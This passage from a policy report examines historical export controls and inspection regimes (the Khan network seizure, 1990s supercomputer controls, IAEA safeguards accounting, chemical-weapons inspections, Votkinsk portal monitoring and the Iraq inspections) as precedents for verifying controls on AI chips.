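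American and British intelligence agencies supplied information that the customs services lacked. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, recounts how they penetrated the network over several years. In autumn 2003 they learned that a German-flagged ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, listed in the ship's papers as "used machine parts". With the consent of Germany and Italy, officials had the ship brought to the Italian port of Taranto in early October. RUSI reports one account in which officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload, so they did not have to search at random or rely on an officer to recognize centrifuge parts. They removed five containers.

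Even with this information, the authorities missed some of the cargo. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) reports that another container of centrifuge parts reached Libya in March 2004. Tahir, the Dubai-based businessman who arranged the shipments, told the Malaysian police that equipment for a Libyan workshop had also been on the *BBC China*, and that nobody had seized it. He said that electrical equipment went to Libya through Dubai two weeks later, and that Khan had sent uranium and some complete centrifuges there by air from Pakistan.

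The five containers held 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the centrifuges Libya had ordered. The seizure mattered more as evidence than as a loss of parts. Within days, a British officer confronted the Libyans with it, and they agreed to a visit by American and British experts. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the seizure also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where investigators found a system designed to run 1,000 centrifuges.

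Relying on intelligence let the network go on trading for years while the CIA held back to learn more. But inspection inside Libya had not exposed the programme either. Libya's safeguards agreement had been in force since 1980, and the IAEA found that the country had carried on undeclared nuclear work for more than 20 years.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, about six months after the seizure. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, explained in Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* (2004) that the network had divided its work between countries. One country might supply the design, a second the factory and a third the port. The resolution therefore requires every state to control goods in transit and for re-export. States must also check end users, control the financing and transport of such trade, and punish violators.

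The resolution closes some legal gaps that Khan used, at least on paper. Malaysia, for example, passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010. But the committee that oversees the resolution depends mainly on states' reports on their own laws and has no power to carry out inspections. Better laws also do little to help an officer recognise an ordinary-looking aluminium part.

### Controls on high-performance computers

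The closest precedent for controls on AI chips is the American effort to control high-performance computers in the 1980s and 1990s. In both cases, governments tried to control commercial hardware that buyers could use for ordinary science, for business or for weapons.

In the 1980s supercomputers were large and expensive, and only a few manufacturers, mostly American and Japanese, could make them. Officials could therefore consider each sale separately and require a security safeguard plan for the most sensitive ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) explains that the buyer signed a list of safeguards set by the Commerce Department, and that the buyer's government sometimes certified it. A plan could require a locked building, a log of who used the machine and regular access for the supplier's staff. It gave the exporting side some evidence of what the machine was doing. India accepted restrictions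 on the use of a Cray supercomputer bought for weather forecasting in the late 1980s.

Case-by-case supervision became harder as powerful computers turned into ordinary commercial products. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers and set export limits based on computer speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia. Exporters could sell machines rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to these countries without a licence if they judged the buyer to be civilian. In 1997 several machines went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without licences.

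Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters now had to notify Commerce before selling any machine in this range to a civilian buyer in tier 3, and government agencies had ten days to object. Commerce also had to visit every exported machine above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery.

The advance notices worked fairly well as a check on buyers. Commerce reviewed 938 of them between February 1998 and March 1999. Agencies objected to 101, mostly because they suspected links to military or weapons work. Commerce approved 16 of these sales, denied 6 and returned 79 applications without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Nine of the suspect buyers had already received American computers without a licence. But some exporters dropped their applications and shipped computers rated below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

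The visits went less well. In the first year, exporters shipped 390 machines and Commerce completed checks on 104.

| Destination | Machines exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China accounted for nearly half the machines and two-thirds of the missing checks. Citing sovereignty, its government refused visits to the 105 machines that arrived before June 1998. That month, the American and Chinese trade ministries reached a non-binding arrangement that allowed visits under certain conditions, including a Chinese end-user certificate for the machine. Another 82 machines then arrived without a certificate because, until January 1999, the US Commerce Department had not issued a rule requiring exporters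 to obtain one. China's refusal therefore explains a little over half of the missing checks in China, and the delay in issuing the American rule explains most of the rest.

The US Commerce Department reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable. That total excluded an unfinished check, which had found that a distributor sold two machines to a military user, apparently in violation of American rules.

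The favourable results are also weaker evidence than they look. If agents had picked the 104 machines at random and always recognised diversion, finding no cases would make a diversion rate above about 3 per cent unlikely. If they recognised it only one time in five, the rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Agents made only one visit in China, so the results provide almost no evidence about the machines there.

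During visits, agents recorded a computer's serial number, looked for upgrades, asked who had remote access, and considered whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. But a computer that is where it should be can run weapons calculations as well as weather models. Johnson (2000), testifying to the Senate for the GAO, said that the visits helped to detect and deter physical diversion but, as agents usually conducted them, "do not verify computer end use".

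### Thresholds and clusters

Ordinary computers were overtaking the machines that agents were trying to visit. The limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose to 12,300 in July 1999. In August 2000, the administration raised it to 28,000 and applied it to military buyers too. By then the fastest mass-market chip alone was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. If Congress had kept the 2,000 limit for visits, agents would have had to visit buyers of desktop computers. Commerce warned in 1999 that the visits would soon become impossible, but it gave the GAO no analysis of when.

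Buyers could also link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster, and higher limits could not solve this problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. In theory, twenty chips rated at 3,500 MTOPS each would be enough, though a real cluster loses some speed in the connections. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. The GAO concluded that the whole system was "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines and could not stop buyers from combining them.

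The measure was also unreliable. MTOPS depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and ignored how fast data moved between its parts. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. A buyer could also order a computer with one chip and three empty slots, then fill the slots with uncontrolled chips.

The GAO collected twelve ideas for repairing the system, most of which did not address clusters. Counting processors would be simpler than measuring speed, but experts could not agree on what counted as one processor. A tag that reported back to the United States would need the buyer's cooperation, and an unsupervised buyer might tamper with it. Officials also warned that remote monitoring could not distinguish one application from another.

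The limits were still harder to set because the administration based them partly on forecasts of what industry would sell within months. A later GAO review, reported in IT World Canada's *GAO*, found that only one of ten companies surveyed had a 32-processor machine, though officials had expected such machines to become widely available. A limit that is too low burdens ordinary trade, but one based on an overly optimistic forecast frees machines that officials could still have controlled.

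The controls had a stronger basis than the failures suggest. GAO's *Export Controls*, published in September 1998, found that subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the overseas market and had to follow American rules. The manufacturers reported losing no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign competitors. For complete high-performance machines, at least, a buyer refused by the United States had few other suppliers.

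Clusters were also an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told the GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The controls may therefore have taken up foreign weapons programmes' time and skilled labour even where they could not deny those programmes computing power.

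The administration also argued that most tier 2 and 3 countries lacked the experience to make much military use of such machines. The GAO was not convinced. The study behind that claim had asked the government which countries could use the computers for which weapons work, and had received few answers. Without that information, neither side could measure how much the controls had delayed anyone. The best evidence for the controls is the narrower finding that advance notices identified some suspect buyers before the machines left, when officials could still stop the sale.

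## What does it take to verify activity inside a country?

An agent who found an exported computer in the right building still could not tell what it was calculating. Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty since the 1940s, because much of the work of making reactor fuel is also a step towards making a bomb.

In early 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, how nations might jointly control atomic energy. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published that March, the consultants unanimously concluded that banning atomic weapons offered no prospect of security if inspection was the only means of enforcement.

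Some of their reasons were technical. Every stage from ore to weapon needed some control, and checking only one stage would not be reliable enough. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a process they had never heard of.

The consultants gave more weight to the human problems. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. Able people would find the work dreary and not want to do it, and Americans would resent foreigners prying into their industry as much as anyone would. Worse, a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

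The consultants still wanted inspection, but they proposed leaving inspectors much less to check by having an international agency own all uranium ore and run all the dangerous plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that if any nation then opened a mine, the mine itself would be a "red light", and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The United States put a revised version of the proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it, and states went on to build national programmes of the kind the consultants thought inspectors could not police.

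### From single items to whole countries

The IAEA, founded in 1957, at first inspected only particular items. A country that bought a reactor abroad would let inspectors visit that reactor and track the fuel that went through it, but it did not have to show them a reactor it had built itself. These safeguards worked much like an end-use check, except that an international body made the visits and repeated them. The IAEA still works this way in India, Israel and Pakistan.

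The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, widened the system to whole countries by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. These comprehensive agreements follow a model, INFCIRC/153, whose objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" (quoted in Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). In practice, inspectors mostly checked what states had declared, and their routine access was limited to agreed points inside declared plants.

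Checks on declared material can still expose undeclared work. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation. Plutonium slowly produces another element, americium, so chemists can estimate when it was separated. Samples that inspectors took at the plant pointed to several operations over about three years. This showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA then asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

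The discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme convinced the IAEA that it needed to look beyond declared sites. Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues (1994), at four American national laboratories, described the agency's new aim as giving assurance both that a state was not diverting declared material and that it had no undeclared nuclear activities. This change led to the Additional Protocol of 1997.

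Under the protocol, a state must declare its research on the fuel cycle, the workshops that make centrifuge parts and the buildings on each nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can ask for "complementary access" to check that the declaration is complete, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for buildings on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories then test for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium.

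The protocol also adds trade checks to safeguards. Every three months, a state reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment, such as centrifuge components, with the quantity and intended location. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm the delivery. If a state that has declared no enrichment plant receives 500 centrifuge rotors, inspectors have an obvious reason to visit. But these reports depend on exporters recognising what they are selling, and the staff of the Malaysian firm in the Khan network apparently did not.

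According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, but 47 of them had no Additional Protocol in force. In those 47, the IAEA has much weaker rights to look for anything the state has not declared.

### Following the material through a plant

Material accountancy is the core of verification at declared sites. It resembles a bank audit, with kilograms of uranium or plutonium in place of money.

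A state first sends the IAEA the plant's design, including its layout and the route material takes through it. For a new plant, the state must do this as soon as it decides to build. The IAEA uses the design to divide the plant into areas and choose the points where staff will measure what goes in and out. Inspectors later visit to confirm that the plant matches the design, since an extra pipe could carry material around a measuring point.

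The operator then keeps a ledger for each area and measures every batch by weighing it and analysing a sample. The state regularly reports the changes to the IAEA. About once a year, staff stop or clear out the process and count everything present.

Inspectors attend the count and test it. They compare the ledger with the state's reports, count the containers and choose some at random to test. A hand-held radiation detector can show within minutes whether a fuel rod contains uranium or a dummy metal. Detecting the removal of a few per cent of the material takes more precise measurements, and inspectors send some samples to the IAEA's laboratories near Vienna. Some checks aim for less than certainty. In one IAEA example, inspectors count all the fresh fuel, then test enough of it to have a 50 per cent chance of finding a crude substitution.

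Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring the same material repeatedly. A seal on a container has unique marks, which technicians record beforehand and compare afterwards. If the seal is intact, the old measurement should still be valid. A camera above a pool of used reactor fuel can show whether anyone has brought in a transport cask. If there is an unexplained gap in the pictures, inspectors usually have to measure the fuel again.

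Finally, inspectors compare the ledger with the count and judge whether measurement error could explain any material unaccounted for.

A small reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, might handle 80 tonnes of fuel a year. The fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so the plant would process about 800 kilograms of plutonium. With a typical measurement error of 1 per cent, the annual plutonium balance will often be wrong by 8 kilograms even if the operator is honest.

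Inspectors could raise an alarm only when the shortfall is so large that an honest plant would exceed it one year in twenty. With normally distributed errors, that means about 1.65 times the typical error, or 13 kilograms. But a plant that had really lost 13 kilograms would set off the alarm only half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be about twice as large:

detectable loss ≈ 3.3 × typical error = 3.3 × 8 kg ≈ 26 kg

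A commercial plant ten times the size would have to lose about 260 kilograms.

Checking the plutonium against the records every month helps inspectors detect a sudden theft. About 67 kilograms of plutonium pass through the small plant in a month, so they could detect a loss of about 2.2 kilograms. Slow diversion is harder to detect. Random errors partly cancel over twelve months, but the errors from a gauge that always reads 1 per cent high add up. An operator who took two-thirds of a kilogram a month, or 8 kilograms a year, might therefore stay within the expected error. Cochran concludes that a state with a large plant could divert 8 kilograms in about a month without detection, unless someone informed on it. Cameras and seals on the pipes and doors make this harder, since the plutonium still has to leave the building.

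Accountancy has a different gap at uranium enrichment plants, where an operator can make extra uranium from undeclared feed. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors mostly use fuel enriched to a few per cent, and the IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent. Particle samples, which inspectors have used since the mid-1990s, are good at revealing secret production of highly enriched uranium. They do not reveal extra reactor-grade uranium made between visits, because its particles look the same as those from declared production. According to Cochran, inspectors in 2005 could not verify a centrifuge plant's stated capacity, so an operator could understate it and hide the surplus.

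### How much material, and how quickly?

The 8 kilograms in these examples is what the IAEA calls a significant quantity of plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Inspectors use it to plan how closely to check a plant. How often they should visit depends on the conversion time, the time a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts. The table gives both figures from the IAEA, along with the standard detection goals that Cochran quotes.

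| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

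A significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes. A smuggler could carry 8 kilograms of plutonium metal in a bag, but 10 tonnes of uranium would need a lorry and then months of processing. The IAEA therefore concentrates on plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA's goal of detecting a loss within one month looks too slow. If a state took plutonium metal the day after an inspection, it could finish making weapon parts by day 10, but inspectors might not notice the loss until day 30. Cochran checked the time needed to turn metal into weapon parts against the Hiroshima bomb, and estimated that Los Alamos made the bomb's last uranium parts in nine days or less. Even if inspectors detected the loss on the first day, the IAEA's board and the Security Council might not have enough time to respond.

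Cochran also argues that the quantities are about eight times too high for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. His organisation estimates that a technically advanced state could get a Hiroshima-sized explosion from 3 kilograms of plutonium, and a less capable one from 6. The advisory group that proposed the quantities in 1977 called them provisional guidelines for planning, and a state making its first bomb would probably want more than the minimum. But if the true figure for plutonium were 1 kilogram, the small reprocessing plant could lose enough for 26 bombs before its annual balance reliably showed the loss.

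Accountancy is still useful despite these objections. A state might get enough material for one bomb from a commercial reprocessing plant by diverting a little at a time, but to get enough for ten quickly, it would have to take large amounts past cameras and seals or expel the inspectors, and either would be a warning.

### What the system costs

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. For 2024, the IAEA counted more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

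The IAEA has budgeted €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or 39 per cent of its regular operating budget (*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). That is about €57,000 for each field verification, though the money also pays for laboratories, equipment and analysts. Member states have frozen the budget at its 2025 level in cash terms, while the number of plants under safeguards keeps rising.

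The IAEA has a core group of just over 275 inspectors for the whole world, fewer than the 300 that the consultants of 1946 expected to need for one plant. The consultants were clearly wrong to doubt that governments would tolerate inspectors and that suitable people would take the job. But the comparison slightly overstates the IAEA's achievement, because the 300 would have watched people as well as material, and would have worked inside rival great powers. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have accepted safeguards only at selected facilities, so the IAEA has never tried the kind of inspection the consultants thought impossible.

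Inspectors also need continued access. In February 2026, the IAEA had to stop all its field verification in Iran because of the war (IAEA 2026).

### Chemical plants and their secrets

Chemical inspectors have a much larger industry to cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons completely, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks.

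The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, along with other chemicals that have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains weapons ingredients with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. States declare the plants that make, and in some cases use, more than set amounts of these chemicals. They also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because the same equipment might be able to make weapons.

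States also report their imports and exports of the listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the figures and often finds that two countries' records of the same trade disagree.

The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice before a routine inspection of a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 or unlisted one. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration, and look for signs of a Schedule 1 chemical. Unlike nuclear inspectors, they do not try to account for every kilogram. The OPCW carries out about 240 industry inspections in a normal year, and no country has to accept more than 20 a year at its Schedule 3 and unlisted plants combined. In a country with 1,000 such plants, that limit could mean an average of 50 years between inspections of the same plant.

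Companies worry that inspectors will learn how they make their products. The main answer is managed access, in which the inspected side limits what inspectors see but must still convince them that it is complying. Staff may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. They may let one inspector into a room instead of the whole team, or let the inspectors choose a few of many rooms at random. Inspectors can also set their chemical analyser to report only substances on the convention's lists, so they learn whether a sample contains a sarin ingredient but not the recipe for a new drug.

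Managed access reduces what Coe and Vaynman would call the security cost of inspection, but it also makes cheating easier to hide. Inspectors can't tell whether a sheet over a reactor vessel hides a patented design or an illegal one. The convention therefore requires a host that refuses access to make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way. Inspectors who remain unsatisfied can say so in their report.

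The rules for managed access are most detailed for challenge inspections, which can cover any place in a member's territory, declared or not. The host may not refuse an inspection, although three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can block a request within 12 hours. Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. The host can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the final perimeter, so it may have five days to clean up the site. To limit what the host can remove, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, though not people or private cars.

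No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force. A government that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence. The request may also prompt one in return. Some officials think the mere possibility of an inspection deters cheating, but nobody can measure that, and any deterrent effect has probably weakened after almost three decades without a known request.

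Syria shows what can go wrong without a challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW oversaw their removal and destruction, but its investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in March 2017. After the government fell, the OPCW estimated in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have had links to the programme, compared with the 27 the old government had declared. OPCW staff had asked for years about gaps in the declaration, but no member requested a challenge inspection.

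### A border post at a factory gate

Portal monitoring avoids most arguments over trade secrets because monitors stay outside the buildings. The 1987 INF Treaty made it necessary because it required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 missiles but allowed it to keep making a long-range missile, the SS-25, at a plant in Votkinsk. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so a satellite photograph of a canister on a train would not show which missile was inside.

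From July 1988, up to 30 American monitors lived beside the Votkinsk plant and watched its gate day and night. Up to 30 Soviet monitors did the same at Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II missile. The treaty allowed the arrangement to last 13 years.

The Votkinsk plant had to send all its large cargo through one exit, and monitors could patrol the perimeter to make sure it did. Sensors measured each departing lorry or railway wagon, and anything too small or too light to hold a banned missile could leave at once. Monitors could look inside the rest and measure the contents. The Soviet side declared each missile it sent out, and eight times a year the Americans could have a canister opened and look inside.

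They also installed a large X-ray machine called CargoScan. It imaged only part of each canister, enough to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 without showing how the permitted missile worked. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about the procedures for using it, and the plant sent out a few missiles without scanning them. Everyone knew exactly which missiles these were. The United States protested, and the dispute was over within weeks.

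Monitors at a gate can check every large load, whereas customs officers check only 2 per cent. The monitors are also looking for one object of known size. In the earlier arithmetic, both the share of loads opened and the chance of recognising the goods are therefore close to 100 per cent. This depends on the object being large. A missile stage fills a railway wagon, but someone could carry an AI chip out of a data centre in a rucksack, which is a problem for any similar scheme there.

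The arrangement takes a lot of labour for what it covers. Thirty people living at one gate all year amount to 10,950 person-days, while the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023 verifying nuclear material worldwide.

The START I treaty of 1991 kept monitors at Votkinsk and added them at Promontory in Utah and Pavlohrad in Ukraine. When START I expired in December 2009, the Americans left Votkinsk. The successor treaty, New START, relied instead on 48 hours' notice before each new missile left the plant, serial numbers, and inspections at bases. By then the two sides evidently thought they could get enough information without permanent monitors.

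Monitors at Votkinsk could not see what other factories were making. Under the treaty, a second factory would have been expensive and its missiles hard to hide, because the Soviet Union would have had to duplicate a large plant and then test and deploy the missiles without satellites noticing. But the dispute that ended the INF Treaty was about a missile made elsewhere and designed by a different company, so even perfect monitoring at the Votkinsk gate would not have helped. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Russia denied that the missile broke the range limit.

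### Looking for what nobody has declared

At a declared site, inspectors know where to look and what they should find. To show that a country has no secret site, they would have to rule out every building where one might be.

Enrichment plants have also become easier to hide. The consultants of 1946 noted that the plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year would need about 500 square metres, roughly the floor area of a small supermarket, and less than 100 kilowatts. The centrifuges work under vacuum, so a leak mostly draws air in, and very little uranium escapes for outsiders to detect.

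Finding nothing is weak evidence that a state has no secret plant. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that one exists, and that their search would find it 30 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 3.6 per cent. A search that worked 95 per cent of the time would lower it to about 0.3 per cent, but no one can search a whole country that well.

Analysts have a better chance of detection if they look for a whole programme instead of a single building. A state that starts from nothing has to obtain uranium, convert it to gas, enrich it and make metal. If each of these four steps has an independent 30 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴), and finding nothing would lower the estimated probability that a programme exists from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. A state with a large civil industry is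 harder to check than one with almost no industry, because it can do some steps openly and may need to hide only one.

The IAEA plans its work in a similar way. Its analysts list the routes by which each state could get weapon material and estimate how long each would take, using a model of a secret plant that experts from member states helped define. The IAEA gives the most attention to routes that would take two years or less, especially those involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. To find undeclared steps, it relies on complementary access and on headquarters staff, who study trade reports, satellite images and scientific papers.

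Complementary access visits are a small part of the IAEA's fieldwork. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives 183 complementary accesses out of 3,011 field verifications, or about 6 per cent. That low share may be sensible, since a visit is of little use until analysts have identified a place to inspect.

The IAEA's annual findings reflect the difference in difficulty. The agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use when it has checked the declared material and found no sign of undeclared material or activities. According to the EU's statement to the IAEA's board in June 2026, the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating the evidence for another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol.

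## What did each kind of check contribute in Iraq and Iran, where both were used?

Iraq and Iran offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of check, because foreign governments have watched what both countries buy and foreign inspectors have worked inside them. The comparison is still far from controlled. When inspectors with new powers arrived in Iraq in 1991, the country had just lost a war and was under a trade embargo, and foreign intelligence agencies helped the inspectors decide where to look. Iran negotiated the terms of its most intensive inspections and later withdrew from them. In both countries, evidence from one kind of check often prompted the other.

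The earlier checks in Iraq can be compared with later findings of a kind that nobody has for Iran. After the American-led invasion of 2003, a team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons and questioned captured officials. Its findings show roughly what the earlier checks got right and wrong, although the officials had reasons to lie and looters had stripped many sites.

### What the checks had missed in Iraq by 1991

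Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited only Iraq's declared nuclear material, including reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. *Nuclear*, part of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, describes a secret weapons programme that had grown to several thousand people. Some of them processed undeclared uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which inspectors had no routine right to enter.

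Trade records were incomplete even for uranium. Between 1979 and 1982, Iraq bought about 486 tonnes of yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate, and 33 tonnes of natural uranium dioxide. It told the IAEA about the first yellowcake shipments from Portugal and Niger, but not about later ones or any of the 29 tonnes of dioxide from Brazil. Complete reports from the sellers would have exposed these omissions, but not the 168 tonnes of yellowcake that Iraq made from its own phosphate ore, about a quarter of all the yellowcake it obtained.

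Iraq also built factories to make equipment for electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to pull apart beams of heavier and lighter uranium atoms. Iraq began building a large separation plant at Tarmiya in late 1987. Export controls could reveal little about equipment made inside the country.

The controls had a better chance against Iraq's centrifuge programme, which depended on foreign help, but they failed there too. In August 1988, German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad. Iraq then signed contracts with European firms for the technology to make the parts, and by early 1991 it had one centrifuge running on a test stand.

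After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to take highly enriched reactor fuel that was under safeguards, enrich it further and make a single bomb. Safeguards exist mainly to detect this kind of diversion, but inspectors did not learn of the plan until 1995. Technical problems seem to have hindered the plan more than the risk of detection did.

### How inspectors uncovered the programme

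After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights. The IAEA took charge of nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), covered missiles, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Iraq left its enrichment programme out of its declaration of April 1991. At the end of May, officials received orders to hide the equipment and papers.

Access to sites, guided by intelligence, exposed the electromagnetic programme. In June and July, IAEA inspectors seized parts of the separation machines. Iraq then admitted to the programme and dug up large quantities of buried equipment. In late September, inspectors seized documents about weapons design, and Iraq acknowledged a site at Al Athir where it had planned to develop and assemble bombs.

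Inspectors made less progress on centrifuges. Iraq maintained that its centrifuge work had been a small research project at Tuwaitha, but the real centre was elsewhere in Baghdad. In August 1995 Husayn Kamil, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programme, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents and equipment and admitted the plan to use the reactor fuel. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq appears to have cooperated from then on, though inspectors never received the full set of papers from the German engineers.

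Trade evidence contributed most in the biological case. UNSCOM inspectors had visited Al-Hakam, a plant that Iraq said made animal feed, but had not disproved the claim. UNSCOM then learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Iraqi hospitals could have used only a small fraction of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents, and after Kamil's defection it admitted putting them in weapons. The United Nations chronology *UNSCOM* records that inspectors supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam in 1996.

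The suppliers' records showed how much growth medium had entered Iraq. Inspectors inside the country could then ask where it had gone, and Iraq could not give a convincing explanation.

### Resolution 1051, step by step

The Security Council also wanted a lasting way to stop Iraq from rebuilding. Inspectors would visit factories indefinitely, and governments would tell them about sensitive goods on their way to Iraq. The Council approved this reporting mechanism in Resolution 1051 in March 1996. *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (1996) describes it as a way to provide timely information, "not a regime for international licensing".

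The details are in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (1995). Suppose an Iraqi vaccine factory wanted ten fermenters, the vats in which microbes grow:

1. Iraq notified the inspectors' centre in Baghdad before shipment. The centre passed the notice to a joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit in New York.
2. The unit gave the purchase a number, and Iraq passed the number to the seller.
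3. The seller's government sent the unit its own notice, with the seller, the goods, the end user and the expected shipping date.
4. When the fermenters arrived, copies of the papers travelled with them from the border to the factory.
5. Inspectors could tag the fermenters, add them to the site's records and return to see whether they were still there.

If Iraq reported ten fermenters and the seller's government reported twelve, inspectors would know to look for two more. If both reported ten but inspectors found only eight at the factory, someone had probably moved two elsewhere in Iraq. Iraq also had to report any sensitive goods it exported, so that inspectors could account for items that had left the country.

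The mechanism also covered smuggling through third countries. If goods were redirected to Iraq after leaving the country that made them, the country they were passing through had to report them once it learned of the change.

An unreported import was a violation in itself. If inspectors found a fermenter that Iraq had not reported as required, they would presume that Iraq had bought it for a forbidden purpose, and could have it removed or destroyed. They no longer had to prove what the machine was for, which is often the hardest part of an inspection. The "red light" in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have worked the same way.

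The mechanism required sellers' governments to report only items the lists named specifically, while Iraq also had to report items that fitted a general description. If Iraq seemed to be buying more than its civilian industry needed, the unit could recommend that states stop new sales but could not forbid them. Because inspectors could search anywhere in Iraq without notice, the designers thought many imports could be left unopened. The designers knew of no other trade control backed by such rights.

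The Council intended the mechanism mainly for use after sanctions ended. But inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and the sanctions lasted until 2003, so nobody learned how well the mechanism would have worked under ordinary trade.

### What were the aluminium tubes for?

For the next four years, outsiders had to judge Iraq largely from intelligence and evidence of its purchases. Iraq evaded the embargo extensively. *Regime Finance and Procurement*, another part of the Iraq Survey Group's report, estimates that Iraq raised more than $11 billion outside UN control between the early 1990s and 2003. Front companies and middlemen disguised goods, hid the real buyer or changed the destination. The embargo still limited what Iraq could import, but purchases for missile programmes grew after the inspectors left.

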